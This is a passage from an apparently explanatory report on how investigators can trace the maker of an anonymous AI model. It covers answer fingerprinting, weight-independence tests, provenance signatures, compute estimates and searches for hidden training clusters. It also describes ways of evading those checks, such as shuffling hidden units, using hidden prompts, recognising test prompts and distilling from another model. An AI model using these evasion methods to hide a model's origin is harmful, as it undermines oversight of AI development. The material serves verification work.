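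Rare answers are the most informative. Suppose the 94 models gave 20 different smells, and one model answered "petrichor" six times out of eight while another never did. Their estimated probabilities of giving that answer are 6.1/10.1 and 0.1/10.1, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. Picking the model with the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence was right only 65% of the time on similar data, because one answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution.

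The author also tested the method on ten models run by another host, DeepInfra, and recorded the guesses before looking at the answer key. All ten were right, but with so few models the true accuracy could be as low as 69%. A hidden prompt telling the model it was an assistant named Ava reduced accuracy on 14 models from 98% to 86%.

A single reply can be enough to identify a model if it contains many choices. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to write 294 integers between 1 and 355 on instinct. They trained one classifier on statistics, such as how often each number and each final digit appeared, and another on the order of the numbers, then combined the two. The combined classifier identified the right model for 92.7% of 756 test replies, and averaging over four replies raised this to 97.1%. Removing the order classifier lowered accuracy by only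 about 1.5 percentage points, so most of the information was in the statistics.

Meng and colleagues did not control the hidden prompts, reasoning settings or interfaces used to produce the replies. If most replies from one model came through one app, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the app. A service could also spot a request for 294 integers far more easily than a request to name a smell.

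AdaptPrint takes a different approach because it begins with the unknown model's own words. An assistant model writes a question suited to the service, such as a programming question for a coding tool, and the investigator records the reply. The investigator then tests each candidate in three ways:

- asking it the same question;
- giving it the opening of the unknown model's reply and asking it to continue;
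- showing it the whole exchange and asking a follow-up question, which the unknown model also answers.

The program scores how closely each candidate's text resembles the unknown model's in meaning and wording. Continuing a reply works well because a long stretch of text outweighs the effect of a hidden prompt. Over three opening questions, the method picked the right one of 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% when the questions were asked alone.

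Its weakest result was on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which it recognised in fewer than 10 of 18 cases. That model writes unusually long answers, which the measure of shared wording penalised. A different measure raised the score to 13 of 18 but lowered accuracy across all models to 32.4%, so an investigator who didn't already suspect Xiaomi would have had no reason to switch.

| Method | Answers collected | Known models | Correct identification | Tested on models outside the list |
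|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | 42 | Over 95% | Presented as a possible use |
| Bruckner | 15 or 30 for each of 40 task and language combinations | 165 | 59.5% (family of a removed model) | Only as members of known families |
| *Forty Questions* | 40 | 94 | 92.5% | No |
| Meng and colleagues | 1 list of 294 integers | 51 | 92.7% | No |
| AdaptPrint | 2 for each of 3 questions | 27 | 80.6% | Yes |

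### When the maker is not on the list

Most of these percentages apply only when the true answer is among the candidates. A program that always picks the nearest candidate will misattribute any model from an unknown developer, because it cannot answer "none of these". *Forty Questions* correctly identifies models in its collection 92.5% of the time, but it would misidentify every model from a new maker. Recognising that a sample belongs to no known class is called the open-set problem, and it is the part of attribution that matters most in a search for undeclared developers.

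Bruckner's results show what this failure might look like. He labelled 17 models from smaller or unrelated vendors "other". The published rates imply that the method gave only one of them that label and assigned the remaining 16 to well-known families. Some of those assignments reflect real ancestry. Cogito v2.1, for example, descends from DeepSeek V3, and its three nearest neighbours were DeepSeek models. But the method would also have found a nearest neighbour for a model with no such ancestor.

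A program that uses a threshold can reject every candidate, but Bruckner's equal-error threshold is too loose for this. It accepts 7.3% of false claims, so an investigator who compared a completely new model with all 165 candidates would expect about 12 false matches. These would probably cluster among related models, which could look like convincing evidence that the new model belongs to their family.

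AdaptPrint is one of the few methods whose developers tested it on models missing from the candidate list. It accepts the top candidate only if that candidate's similarity score beats the runner-up's by a set margin. Li and colleagues removed the true model from the list and counted how often AdaptPrint still returned a match. Raising the margin made it reject more of the absent models but also more correct matches, and they judged margins of 0.01 to 0.0125 a good compromise. In one version of the test, the list had 12 models from 12 developers, so removing the true model also removed its maker. That is close to the real problem, though an investigator would have to consider far more than 12 known developers.

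The margin rule can be too strict or too lenient. If two versions of GLM score 0.620 and 0.615, the program rejects both, even though the family is fairly clear. If an unknown developer has trained its model on one rival's answers, that rival may lead by a wide margin, and the program will wrongly name it as the maker with high confidence.

*Forty Questions* also cites FLIPS, a method based on requests for random binary sequences, with a reported accuracy of 90% in an open-set test. But FLIPS counts the same model with a different hidden prompt as a separate instance, so that figure doesn't measure how often it would recognise a new maker. A better test would leave out every model from one developer, including anything built on that developer's weights, and repeat this for each developer.

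Even a reliable result of "none of these" would not prove that the maker was new. A known company may have retrained a model so heavily that it no longer resembles the family it came from. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from Meta's Llama, but Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any version of Llama.

### False kinship

A model's answers can suggest the wrong developer, as happened with Hunter Alpha. An engineer who examined the model called its reasoning style probably the strongest signal of its origin, and many developers concluded from that style that DeepSeek had made it. The actual maker was Xiaomi, whose model team leader, Luo Fuli, had previously worked at DeepSeek.

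The resemblance has several possible explanations. DeepSeek publishes models that write out their reasoning, so any company can train on that text. Luo and her colleagues may have used similar training methods. People expecting DeepSeek's next model may also have seen a likeness that a measurement would not have confirmed. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations. When Bruckner later measured MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a newer model in the same line, it fell among the Qwen models rather than DeepSeek's, so a different test of behaviour might have produced a different wrong answer.

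Distillation makes models from different developers look related, because a distilled model picks up the phrasing, refusals and characteristic words of the model it learned from. Shared training data has a weaker influence but affects more models, because most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, which now include a lot of writing by popular models. Style is good evidence of who made a model only if rival developers' models write differently. In early 2026, DeepSeek's reasoning style was probably too common among Chinese developers' models to be good evidence that DeepSeek had made a particular model.

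The origin of Palmyra X5 is harder to establish. The American company Writer sells it as its own model and has not named a base model, though it has named GLM-5.2 as the base of the next version, Palmyra x6. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5's answers were as close to those of the open-weight Qwen3 235B as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. *Forty Questions* found that each of these two models was the other's nearest neighbour. This is much stronger evidence of a shared origin than a similar reasoning style, and Writer may well have started from Qwen's weights. But both studies measured answers, and heavy training on Qwen's output might produce the same match.

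#### What a model writes about itself

Pasquini and colleagues asked models to identify themselves and got many wrong answers. SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, called itself GPT-3. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. Most of these mistakes probably come from training on other models' answers, in which those names appear. Only one model they tested correctly gave its exact version. An operator can also supply any name in a hidden prompt.

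Wrong answers can still help if they are consistent. "Who created you?" was the most useful question of its kind in LLMmap because each model tended to repeat its own reply, true or false. An investigator should therefore compare the reply with those of known models rather than assume it is true.

A model's description of itself is stronger evidence when independent measurements agree with it. *Forty Questions* examined a service that was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. The service identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three attempts, and its token counts for three messages exactly matched Gemma 4's. The host insisted that it was running Llama. Six days after the author reported the finding, the service was no longer on OpenRouter.

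Stated knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model supposedly knows nothing, are weak evidence for similar reasons. A model may repeat a date from another model's answers, take it from a hidden prompt or make it up. The dates models give are unreliable in general. *Forty Questions* found that GPT-5 gave the current date correctly, evidently because something outside the model supplied it, while Mistral's own service invented dates in 2024 and 2025. Asking about real events is somewhat better than asking for a cutoff, but the Ox Alpha case showed that a model's knowledge may identify an older related model instead.

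### Testing for a suspected parent

An investigator who suspects that an unknown model descends from a particular parent can test this by using unrelated models as controls. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending the same prompts to all of these models and counting how often the unknown model's outputs match those of each of the others. The investigator concludes that the unknown model descends from the suspected parent only if it matches that parent significantly more often than it matches the control it matches most often.

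Suppose an unknown model agrees with GLM-5.3 on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. With 300 prompts, chance would very rarely produce such a gap, but with 30 it easily could. The result also depends on the controls. If every control comes from an American company and the unknown model is Chinese, shared training data alone could make GLM-5.3 look like the parent.

In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the method's positive results were right (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (its recall). The largest model tested had four billion parameters, while Hunter Alpha had a trillion. The method also can't easily distinguish a retrained copy of the parent from a model distilled from it, because both agree with the parent more often than unrelated models do.

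*Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the suspected parent's next-token probabilities, so the investigator must be able to see them. It needs only ordinary text from the unknown model. Anyone could build the fingerprint for GLM, whose weights are public, but only the developer could do so for Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because no one else has the full probabilities. The method also assumes that the operator doesn't recognise the test prompts or change the answers to them, which is less reasonable if the operator is hiding a theft than if a company is running an ordinary test.

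A more basic limitation of answers is that many different sets of weights could produce the same words. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, try to recover some of the lost information by replacing words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measuring how much the answer changes. They show that in a very simple one-unit network, this sensitivity contains more than four times as much information about the weights as the output does. The proof relies on an approximation and does not extend to a full language model. In Li and colleagues' tests, the method did better than LLMmap, naming the right model in 48.1% to 78.2% of cases. Shao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which methods that examine the weights directly were almost perfect.

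### Comparing weights

A public release of weights comes with a configuration file that lists the number of layers, their width and other architectural settings. If these match no known model, the developer probably designed its own architecture, and it can't have retrained somebody else's weights without altering their structure. A match is much less informative because developers often copy published designs. One study compared Llama 2 70B with three other models of the same architecture and found that only one was related to it.

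A file hash gives certainty only in a narrow set of cases. If an uploaded file has the same hash as one that Z.ai published, the two files are for all practical purposes identical. But changing a single weight, compressing the model or saving it in another format changes the hash completely, so a mismatch doesn't show whether one model was derived from the other. An investigator can hash each layer separately to find parts that a developer left unchanged.

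Statistical tests can detect a relationship between two models even after every weight has changed. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the study of the four 70B models, starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that two models began training from independent sets of random numbers. A test then produces a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if that assumption is true.

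The method relies on a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order has no effect on the model's output as long as their connections move with them. Unit 5 in one independently trained model therefore has no reason to resemble unit 5 in another. Further training changes the units but leaves them in their original positions. Zhu and colleagues' test works as follows:

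1. It takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.
2. It measures how well the positions of the paired units agree, using Spearman's rank correlation.
3. It converts the correlation to a p-value and combines the results from all the layers.

If a layer had only ten units, two independent models would match in every position about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have far more units, so even a partial match can be overwhelming evidence that the models are not independent.

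Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, of which 69 pairs were related. All 69 had p-values too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the independent pairs had p-values spread between 0 and 1. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls weight-based fingerprints vulnerable to further training, which seems too pessimistic for this test.

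The same study shows why investigators should prefer weights to answers when they have both. Zhu and colleagues also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' next-token predictions. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to Code Llama, which Meta had built from it.

Exact p-values make false alarms easy to control. At a threshold of 0.01, an investigator who compared a new model with 1,000 unrelated ones would expect about ten false matches. Because real relatives produce such tiny p-values, the investigator can lower the threshold to one in a billion and still miss almost none of them.

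The test also confirmed part of Mistral's account of miqu-1-70b, the leaked model. Comparing miqu with Llama 2 70B again gave a p-value too small to represent, even though the leaker had published only compressed copies, while comparing it with Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.571. This establishes that miqu came from Llama 2, but the test could not show that Mistral had done the further training. Only a comparison with Mistral's own files could show that.

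#### Evasion and distillation

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle its hidden units after training. This doesn't affect performance, but it defeats the exact test, which depends on the units' positions. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for layers in which two sets of weights act on the same units. Anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The test pairs one model's units with the other's using each set of weights separately, then checks whether the two pairings agree.

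The robust test gave values near zero for all the related pairs. It still did so when the researchers replaced each of the 32 layers in turn with a wider one and retrained that layer from scratch. The test can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The evidence for its error rates is that the results for 141 independent pairs looked like ordinary p-values, but there is no mathematical guarantee.

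By design, both tests treat a distilled model as independent. For example, Z.ai distilled GLM-5.3-Flash from GLM-5.3. If it started the smaller model from random weights, the tests would correctly find no shared weights. A result of "independent" therefore rules out copied weights, but the same company may still have made both models, or one may have been trained on the other's answers.

*REEF* (2024) compares what happens inside two models while they process the same text. It records the activity of the units in a chosen layer for each of a set of inputs, which gives one table of numbers per model, X and Y. After subtracting the average from each column, it computes a similarity called centred kernel alignment. In its simplest form this is

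CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two models arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 means that the patterns have nothing in common. Shuffling the units doesn't change the score, and the two layers can have different widths. According to the survey, the method is meant to withstand further training, pruning and merging.

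The error rate of a CKA comparison depends on where the investigator sets the threshold, since a CKA score is not a p-value. Independently trained models can score well above zero because they have learned similar things from similar text. It is sensible to calibrate the threshold on models whose history is known and to use REEF alongside a test of shared weights.

All of these methods need the weights of both models. They can show that an anonymous upload came from Llama, Qwen or GLM, but they can't compare it with a closed model unless the developer helps. If somebody uploaded weights stolen from OpenAI, only OpenAI, or someone it trusted with them, could run the decisive test.

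### Signed provenance records

A developer can make the history of its weights easier to check by publishing a signed provenance record. The record contains a hash of the weights and a statement of, for example, who trained the model, when, and from which earlier model. The developer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key approved this exact statement about this exact file, and that nobody has changed either since, but not that the statement is true. A company could sign a record claiming it trained a model from scratch when it had retrained Qwen, and a thief could sign stolen weights with a new key. The reader also needs a reliable way to connect the key to a real organisation. If the model is behind an API, users also can't see whether the answers come from the signed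 file.

A missing record proves very little. Signing is voluntary, and a company testing a model anonymously has a reason not to sign it publicly. Even a harmless change such as compression breaks the link to a signed model, because the compressed copy has a different hash. Someone who leaks or steals weights can also leave the record out.

A company could use the same technique to prove its claim to an anonymous model later. Before the test, it would publish only the hash of the weights. If it released the weights after the reveal, anyone could confirm that it had them before the model appeared. This would expose a rival that tried to claim a popular model after the fact. It would not show who trained the model, because a thief who had the file early enough could publish the same hash.

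## Estimating the compute behind a model

A fingerprint may point to a developer, but it doesn't show whether that developer had enough hardware to train the model. An investigator can check this by estimating the training compute and comparing it with what the suspected developer owns or could rent. The estimate is fairly good when the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. Without those figures the estimate is rough, but it can still distinguish a model that a start-up could afford to train from one that needed a giant data centre.

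### When the size and data are known

As a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the active parameters and D the training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more.

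GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its parts. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, gives 320 billion total parameters, 18 billion of them active, and a training corpus of 30 trillion tokens. Anyone can check the total parameter count because the weights are public. Featherless, which hosts them, lists 321.3 billion in *GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* repeats Z.ai's parameter counts. Outsiders can't check the amount of training data this way and have to rely on Z.ai's figure.

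With those figures,

C ≈ 6 × (18 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak in the number format most developers use for training. If 1,000 chips each ran at 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the training run would take about 94 days. Mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently, and at 25% of the peak the run would take about 150 days. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the 94-day run would cost roughly $4.5 million to $7 million.

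According to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*, the model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, but the press still presented Ox Alpha as a rival to frontier models. Training such a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also a legal threshold in the European Union. Many companies, and probably some governments and universities with large computing centres, could have paid for the training run.

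The same formula gives higher figures for two earlier Z.ai models, using the specifications in BestHub's *GLM-5 Unveiled*:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

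#### What the formula leaves out

These figures cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict its training data. GLM-5.3-Flash went through this stage in full. AMAImedia's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a third-party copy of Z.ai's model card, describes the base model as newly trained, so Z.ai did not simply cut down the weights of the larger GLM-5.3. The formula assumes that Z.ai used each of the 30 trillion tokens once. Repeating any of them would raise the total compute.

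Z.ai then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed. It has not published how much reinforcement learning it did. If the model generated 5 trillion tokens in this stage and Z.ai trained it on all of them, each token would have taken 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and 6 to train on. That would add about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 22%.

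The estimate also excludes the compute Z.ai used to generate synthetic training data and to run the experiments and failed runs its engineers learned from. Together these could easily have taken more compute than the final run. A developer starting from nothing would need to do similar work, though one copying a published recipe would avoid much of it. Even if the whole project took ten times as much compute as the formula gives, 10,000 H100s could have done it in 94 days. Needing that many GPUs would rule out most start-ups but none of the large technology companies.

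### When the size is secret

Most anonymous models come without a parameter count, so an investigator has to infer it from what the service reveals. Speed is the most obvious clue. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the active weights from memory. This gives an upper limit:

active parameters ≤ (memory speed × number of chips) / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

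Exame's *O misterioso modelo de IA da China que roda em chips chineses* (2026) reports that the main chip serving Ox Alpha could read 1.6 trillion bytes per second. Z.ai stored each of the model's weights in one byte. On 21 August, OpenRouter showed the model running at 69 tokens per second. At that speed, it could have had at most 23 billion active parameters if one chip handled each request, or 186 billion if eight chips shared the work. An outsider wouldn't have known the number of chips or even their type.

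The speed also changed, to 26 tokens per second in a later OpenRouter comparison. This raises both limits by a factor of 2.7, although the model presumably stayed the same size. Some services also guess several tokens ahead and check them together, which can make the limit invalid.

Price is also a poor way to estimate a model's active parameters. Ox Alpha was free, so it had no price to analyse. After the launch, Z.ai charged $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, or $0.075 during a discount period, compared with $1.40 for GLM-5.3. If price were proportional to active parameters and GLM-5.3 had 40 billion, like GLM-5, then GLM-5.3-Flash would have about four billion based on its full price, or two billion based on the discounted price, rather than the 18 billion it has.

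#### Counting what a model remembers

A model can't work out when a small museum opened, so it must have stored the year in its weights to answer correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to estimate a model's size without relying on its speed or price. Li considers estimates based on those uncertain by a factor of two or more. He wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, including some about the founding year of an institution and others about what a little-known computer scientist works on.

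Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models whose sizes were public:

A = α log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is the share of correct answers, N is the number of parameters, and α and β are constants. Each tenfold increase in N added about 15.9 percentage points to A. To estimate an unknown model's size, an investigator solves the equation for N.

Li tested the method by removing each model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of them, and the 90% interval extended a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GLM-5.2, whose real size of 744 billion parameters is public, Li estimated one trillion, with a range of 326 billion to 3.3 trillion.

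The method's main weakness is that it underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer. A loss of five points halves the estimate. The method estimated 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, a gap Li attributes to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8 rather than a smaller model. A hidden web search would make a model look larger than it is, because the service could look up facts that the model had never stored.

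Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nearly every developer trains on books such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić gave models fragments of different lengths and measured how often they predicted the next token correctly. He also subtracted their accuracy on little-known texts, to separate memory from general skill, and kept both sets of measurements. A standard statistical method then reduced these hundreds of measurements to one number, z, and he fitted

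N = A × eᴮᶻ

to 19 open-weight models, with A and B as constants. A separate test compared models in pairs to decide which was larger, and was right about 90% of the time when it declared one larger. Nikolić treats the results as lower bounds on total size. They held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models he tried. But he assumes that the operator isn't trying to distort the answers, so a developer with something to hide could defeat the method.

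Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to a model's size, because developers keep finding ways to make small models reason better. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month among models of the same size. An investigator who compared a new model with year-old ones would mistake about 24 points of this progress for the effect of extra size.

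#### From size to compute

Both memory methods estimate total parameters, but the training formula uses active parameters. In Li's data on mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. To use the formula, the investigator has to guess what share of the parameters is active and how much training data the developer used.

Suppose an anonymous model has an estimated one trillion parameters, based on its answers to Li's questions. The three GLM models in the table have between 11 and 19 total parameters for each active one, so 50 to 100 billion active parameters is a reasonable guess. If the developer trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the middle estimate of training compute is about 10²⁵ FLOP. Treating the three errors as independent gives a range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To train the model in 94 days,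 the developer would have needed between 900 and 12,000 H100s.

That range is too wide to distinguish one large laboratory from another. It could still show that a company with a few hundred chips probably didn't train the model alone, unless it had an unusually efficient method or copied most of the model's abilities from another model.

### Why more developers can reach the same level each year

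Z.ai's models show how quickly the compute needed for a given capability can fall. GLM-5.3-Flash took less than half as much pre-training compute as GLM-5, which came out a little over six months earlier. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page describes the new base model as competitive with GLM-5's on most tests. If the two base models were equally capable, Z.ai was cutting the required compute by a factor of about four a year. However, a "competitive" model could still be weaker, and Z.ai chose the tests.

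*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates differ largely because researchers count different things. The lower figure, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also uses, covers improvements in training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead studies finished models, so its approach can also capture gains from better data and later stages of training. It identifies models that matched an earlier model's estimated capability with less compute than any before them, and separately compares models from different dates that used similar compute.

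*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, but that capability grows as if compute were rising by a factor of more than 30. Better methods would account for the remaining factor of nearly seven.

The choice of rate matters a great deal within two years. This table shows how many H100s a developer would need for a 94-day run that produced a model as good as GLM-5.3-Flash:

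| Yearly reduction in compute | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1,000 | 333 | 111 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 60 times | 1,000 | 17 | Less than 1 |

The bottom row is probably unrealistic for a small developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain from a new method depends strongly on how much compute a developer uses. It attributes 88% of the progress it measured between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. A developer with a hundred chips would gain less from such changes than a large laboratory would. This pattern may have changed since 2023, particularly now that companies train models heavily on reasoning.

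Cheaper and faster chips lower the barrier further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI systems may soon automate some of the research behind better training methods, which would speed up the reduction.

#### Distillation

Distillation can lower the cost much more, because others have already paid to train the models it builds on. Suppose a developer takes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, all active, and trains it on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. The formula gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in a week. The answers would cost $250,000 at $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5. The same number of tokens from GLM-5.3-Flash would cost $5,000.

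A model trained on another model's answers would be good mainly at the kinds of task those answers cover, but on a popular programming test it might look like the work of a much larger organisation.

Shared mistakes can suggest that a model shares weights with another or was trained on its outputs. On obscure questions that both models in a pair got wrong, Li counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Versions of a model that share weights did so 30–55% of the time, while the median for pairs from different companies was zero. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o and models from three other companies 36–50% of the time, which Li takes as a sign that it was trained on a mixture of their outputs. A match is a reason to investigate further rather than proof, because many of these comparisons involve only a few dozen shared mistakes.

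#### What would still be out of proportion

These trends make it easier to match the leaders' older models than to surpass their newest ones. If the leaders' compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, a developer with a fixed number of chips will fall behind them even while it catches up with their old models. A small developer matching last year's best model would be roughly consistent with the trends.

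If compute grows 30-fold a year, a model ten months ahead of the public trend would represent about 17 times the compute of the best public model. Assuming the best public model took 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer relying on hardware alone would need 1.7 million H100s for more than nine months to reach that level. Better methods could supply part of the lead, but an unknown developer would have had to discover something all the large laboratories had missed or obtain methods from one of them.

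Wide recall of obscure facts would be another anomaly. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026 and found no clear improvement in factual recall at a given size. He estimated that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. A developer with a few hundred chips could plausibly distil some of GPT-5.5's programming skill, but it would struggle to train a model large enough to store as many facts. If its anonymous model could recall that many without searching the web, it would be more likely that the developer was relaying another company's model or had stolen one.

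### Serving compute as a separate signal

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, since there is no training step. The number of chips needed is therefore

chips = (2 × N × tokens per second) / (useful FLOP per second per chip)

On the day Ox Alpha appeared, OpenCode advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, according to a SiliconANGLE report published while the maker was still unknown. At 18 billion active parameters, processing that many tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, slightly more than the model's pre-training run. This would require about 104,000 chips at the rate used above.

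Actual user traffic was much smaller. News Anyway reported about 23 trillion tokens over six days on OpenRouter, which works out to about 4,000 chips. Exame reported 62 trillion over the same six days for OpenRouter and OpenCode together, or about 10,800 chips. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported the 62 trillion as a single day's traffic in *智譜「牛來」模型算力全由大陸國產晶片支撐 效率或與輝達GPU相當*, but six days fits the OpenRouter counts much better.

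#### Caching

These figures all assume that the service processes every token from scratch. OpenRouter recorded 343 million requests and 27.2 trillion tokens in a week, an average of about 79,000 tokens per request. Few people type that much, but coding agents resend the whole history of a task at every step, and the gateway counts all of it each time.

A service can save its earlier work on that history in a cache and process only the new part. Z.ai offers this feature, and Featherless charges $0.03 per million cached tokens compared with $0.15 for new ones. Nobody has published the cached share of Ox Alpha's traffic. The table assumes 90% and shows what happens if a cached token takes a fifth of the usual compute, as those prices might suggest, or none at all:

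| Traffic | Chips without caching | Cached tokens at one-fifth | Cached tokens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 trillion tokens in six days | 4,000 | 1,100 | 400 |
| 62 trillion tokens in six days | 10,800 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 trillion tokens a day | 104,000 | 29,000 | 10,400 |

Other factors raise these estimates. While a model generates an answer, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so each may do far less than 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A service also needs spare chips for busy hours. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that Ox Alpha's operator had between several hundred and perhaps twenty thousand chips in use.

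At the regular input price, the free test's 62 trillion tokens would have cost users about $9 million without caching, or $2.6 million with 90% of them cached. Z.ai's own costs may have been lower, but few hobbyists or small start-ups could have given that much away in a week.

#### Z.ai's claim about Chinese chips

Z.ai says that all the traffic in the test ran on Chinese chips, and many outlets repeated the claim, including Yicai Global in *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page refers to "tens of thousands" of accelerators, but Global Times cites a technical document from the company that gives the cluster's size as more than 100,000. The larger number may include chips that were serving Z.ai's other customers.

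The company would not confirm who supplied the chips. Chinese media named Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and Exame identifies the main chip as Moore Threads' MTT S5000, which has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit format. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 of these chips could process 96 trillion tokens a day, very close to the capacity that OpenCode advertised. The two claims are therefore consistent, but both probably came from Z.ai. Traffic during the test never came near that capacity and averaged about a tenth of it.

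Z.ai also claims that software improvements tripled the cluster's performance and brought its cost per token close to that of Nvidia's chips. No outsider has published a check of these claims or of the chips' origin. Users could measure the speed of the answers but could not tell which hardware produced them.

Investigators can rule out operators who lack the chips to handle a model's traffic, but this excludes almost nobody when traffic is light. According to Exame, GLM-5.3-Flash needs about 386 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a single server with eight high-end chips. Someone who stole weights of that size could serve a small group of customers from one rented machine.

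## Searching for undeclared training clusters

If a model seems to have needed 10,000 chips and none of its possible makers appears to own that many, an investigator can look for the cluster that trained it. A cluster of that size needs buildings, cooling, electricity, suppliers and staff, all of which leave traces. Most of these traces are much harder to detect when the cluster is smaller, and an owner can eliminate some by renting chips or hiding them.

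### Chips, megawatts and buildings

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then another 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads, which would bring the peak to about 180 to 210 MW. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that xAI's Colossus needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 150 MW per 100,000, which is between these figures. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a round figure of one kilowatt per chip, while the table uses a range of one to two kilowatts.

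| H100 chips | Power | Visible signs | Data centres this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–2 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Up to 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10–20 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a fairly small building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 |
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | Long rows of cooling units and generators, and a substation | At least several dozen |

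The first two counts are based on a 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and the true numbers are probably higher now. A cluster of a thousand chips would not stand out, while one of ten thousand would look odd to an analyst already examining the right building. A cluster of a hundred thousand would be hard to miss but could be mistaken for another commercial AI data centre, since the 99 sites in Epoch AI's inventory average about 160 MW of computing equipment.

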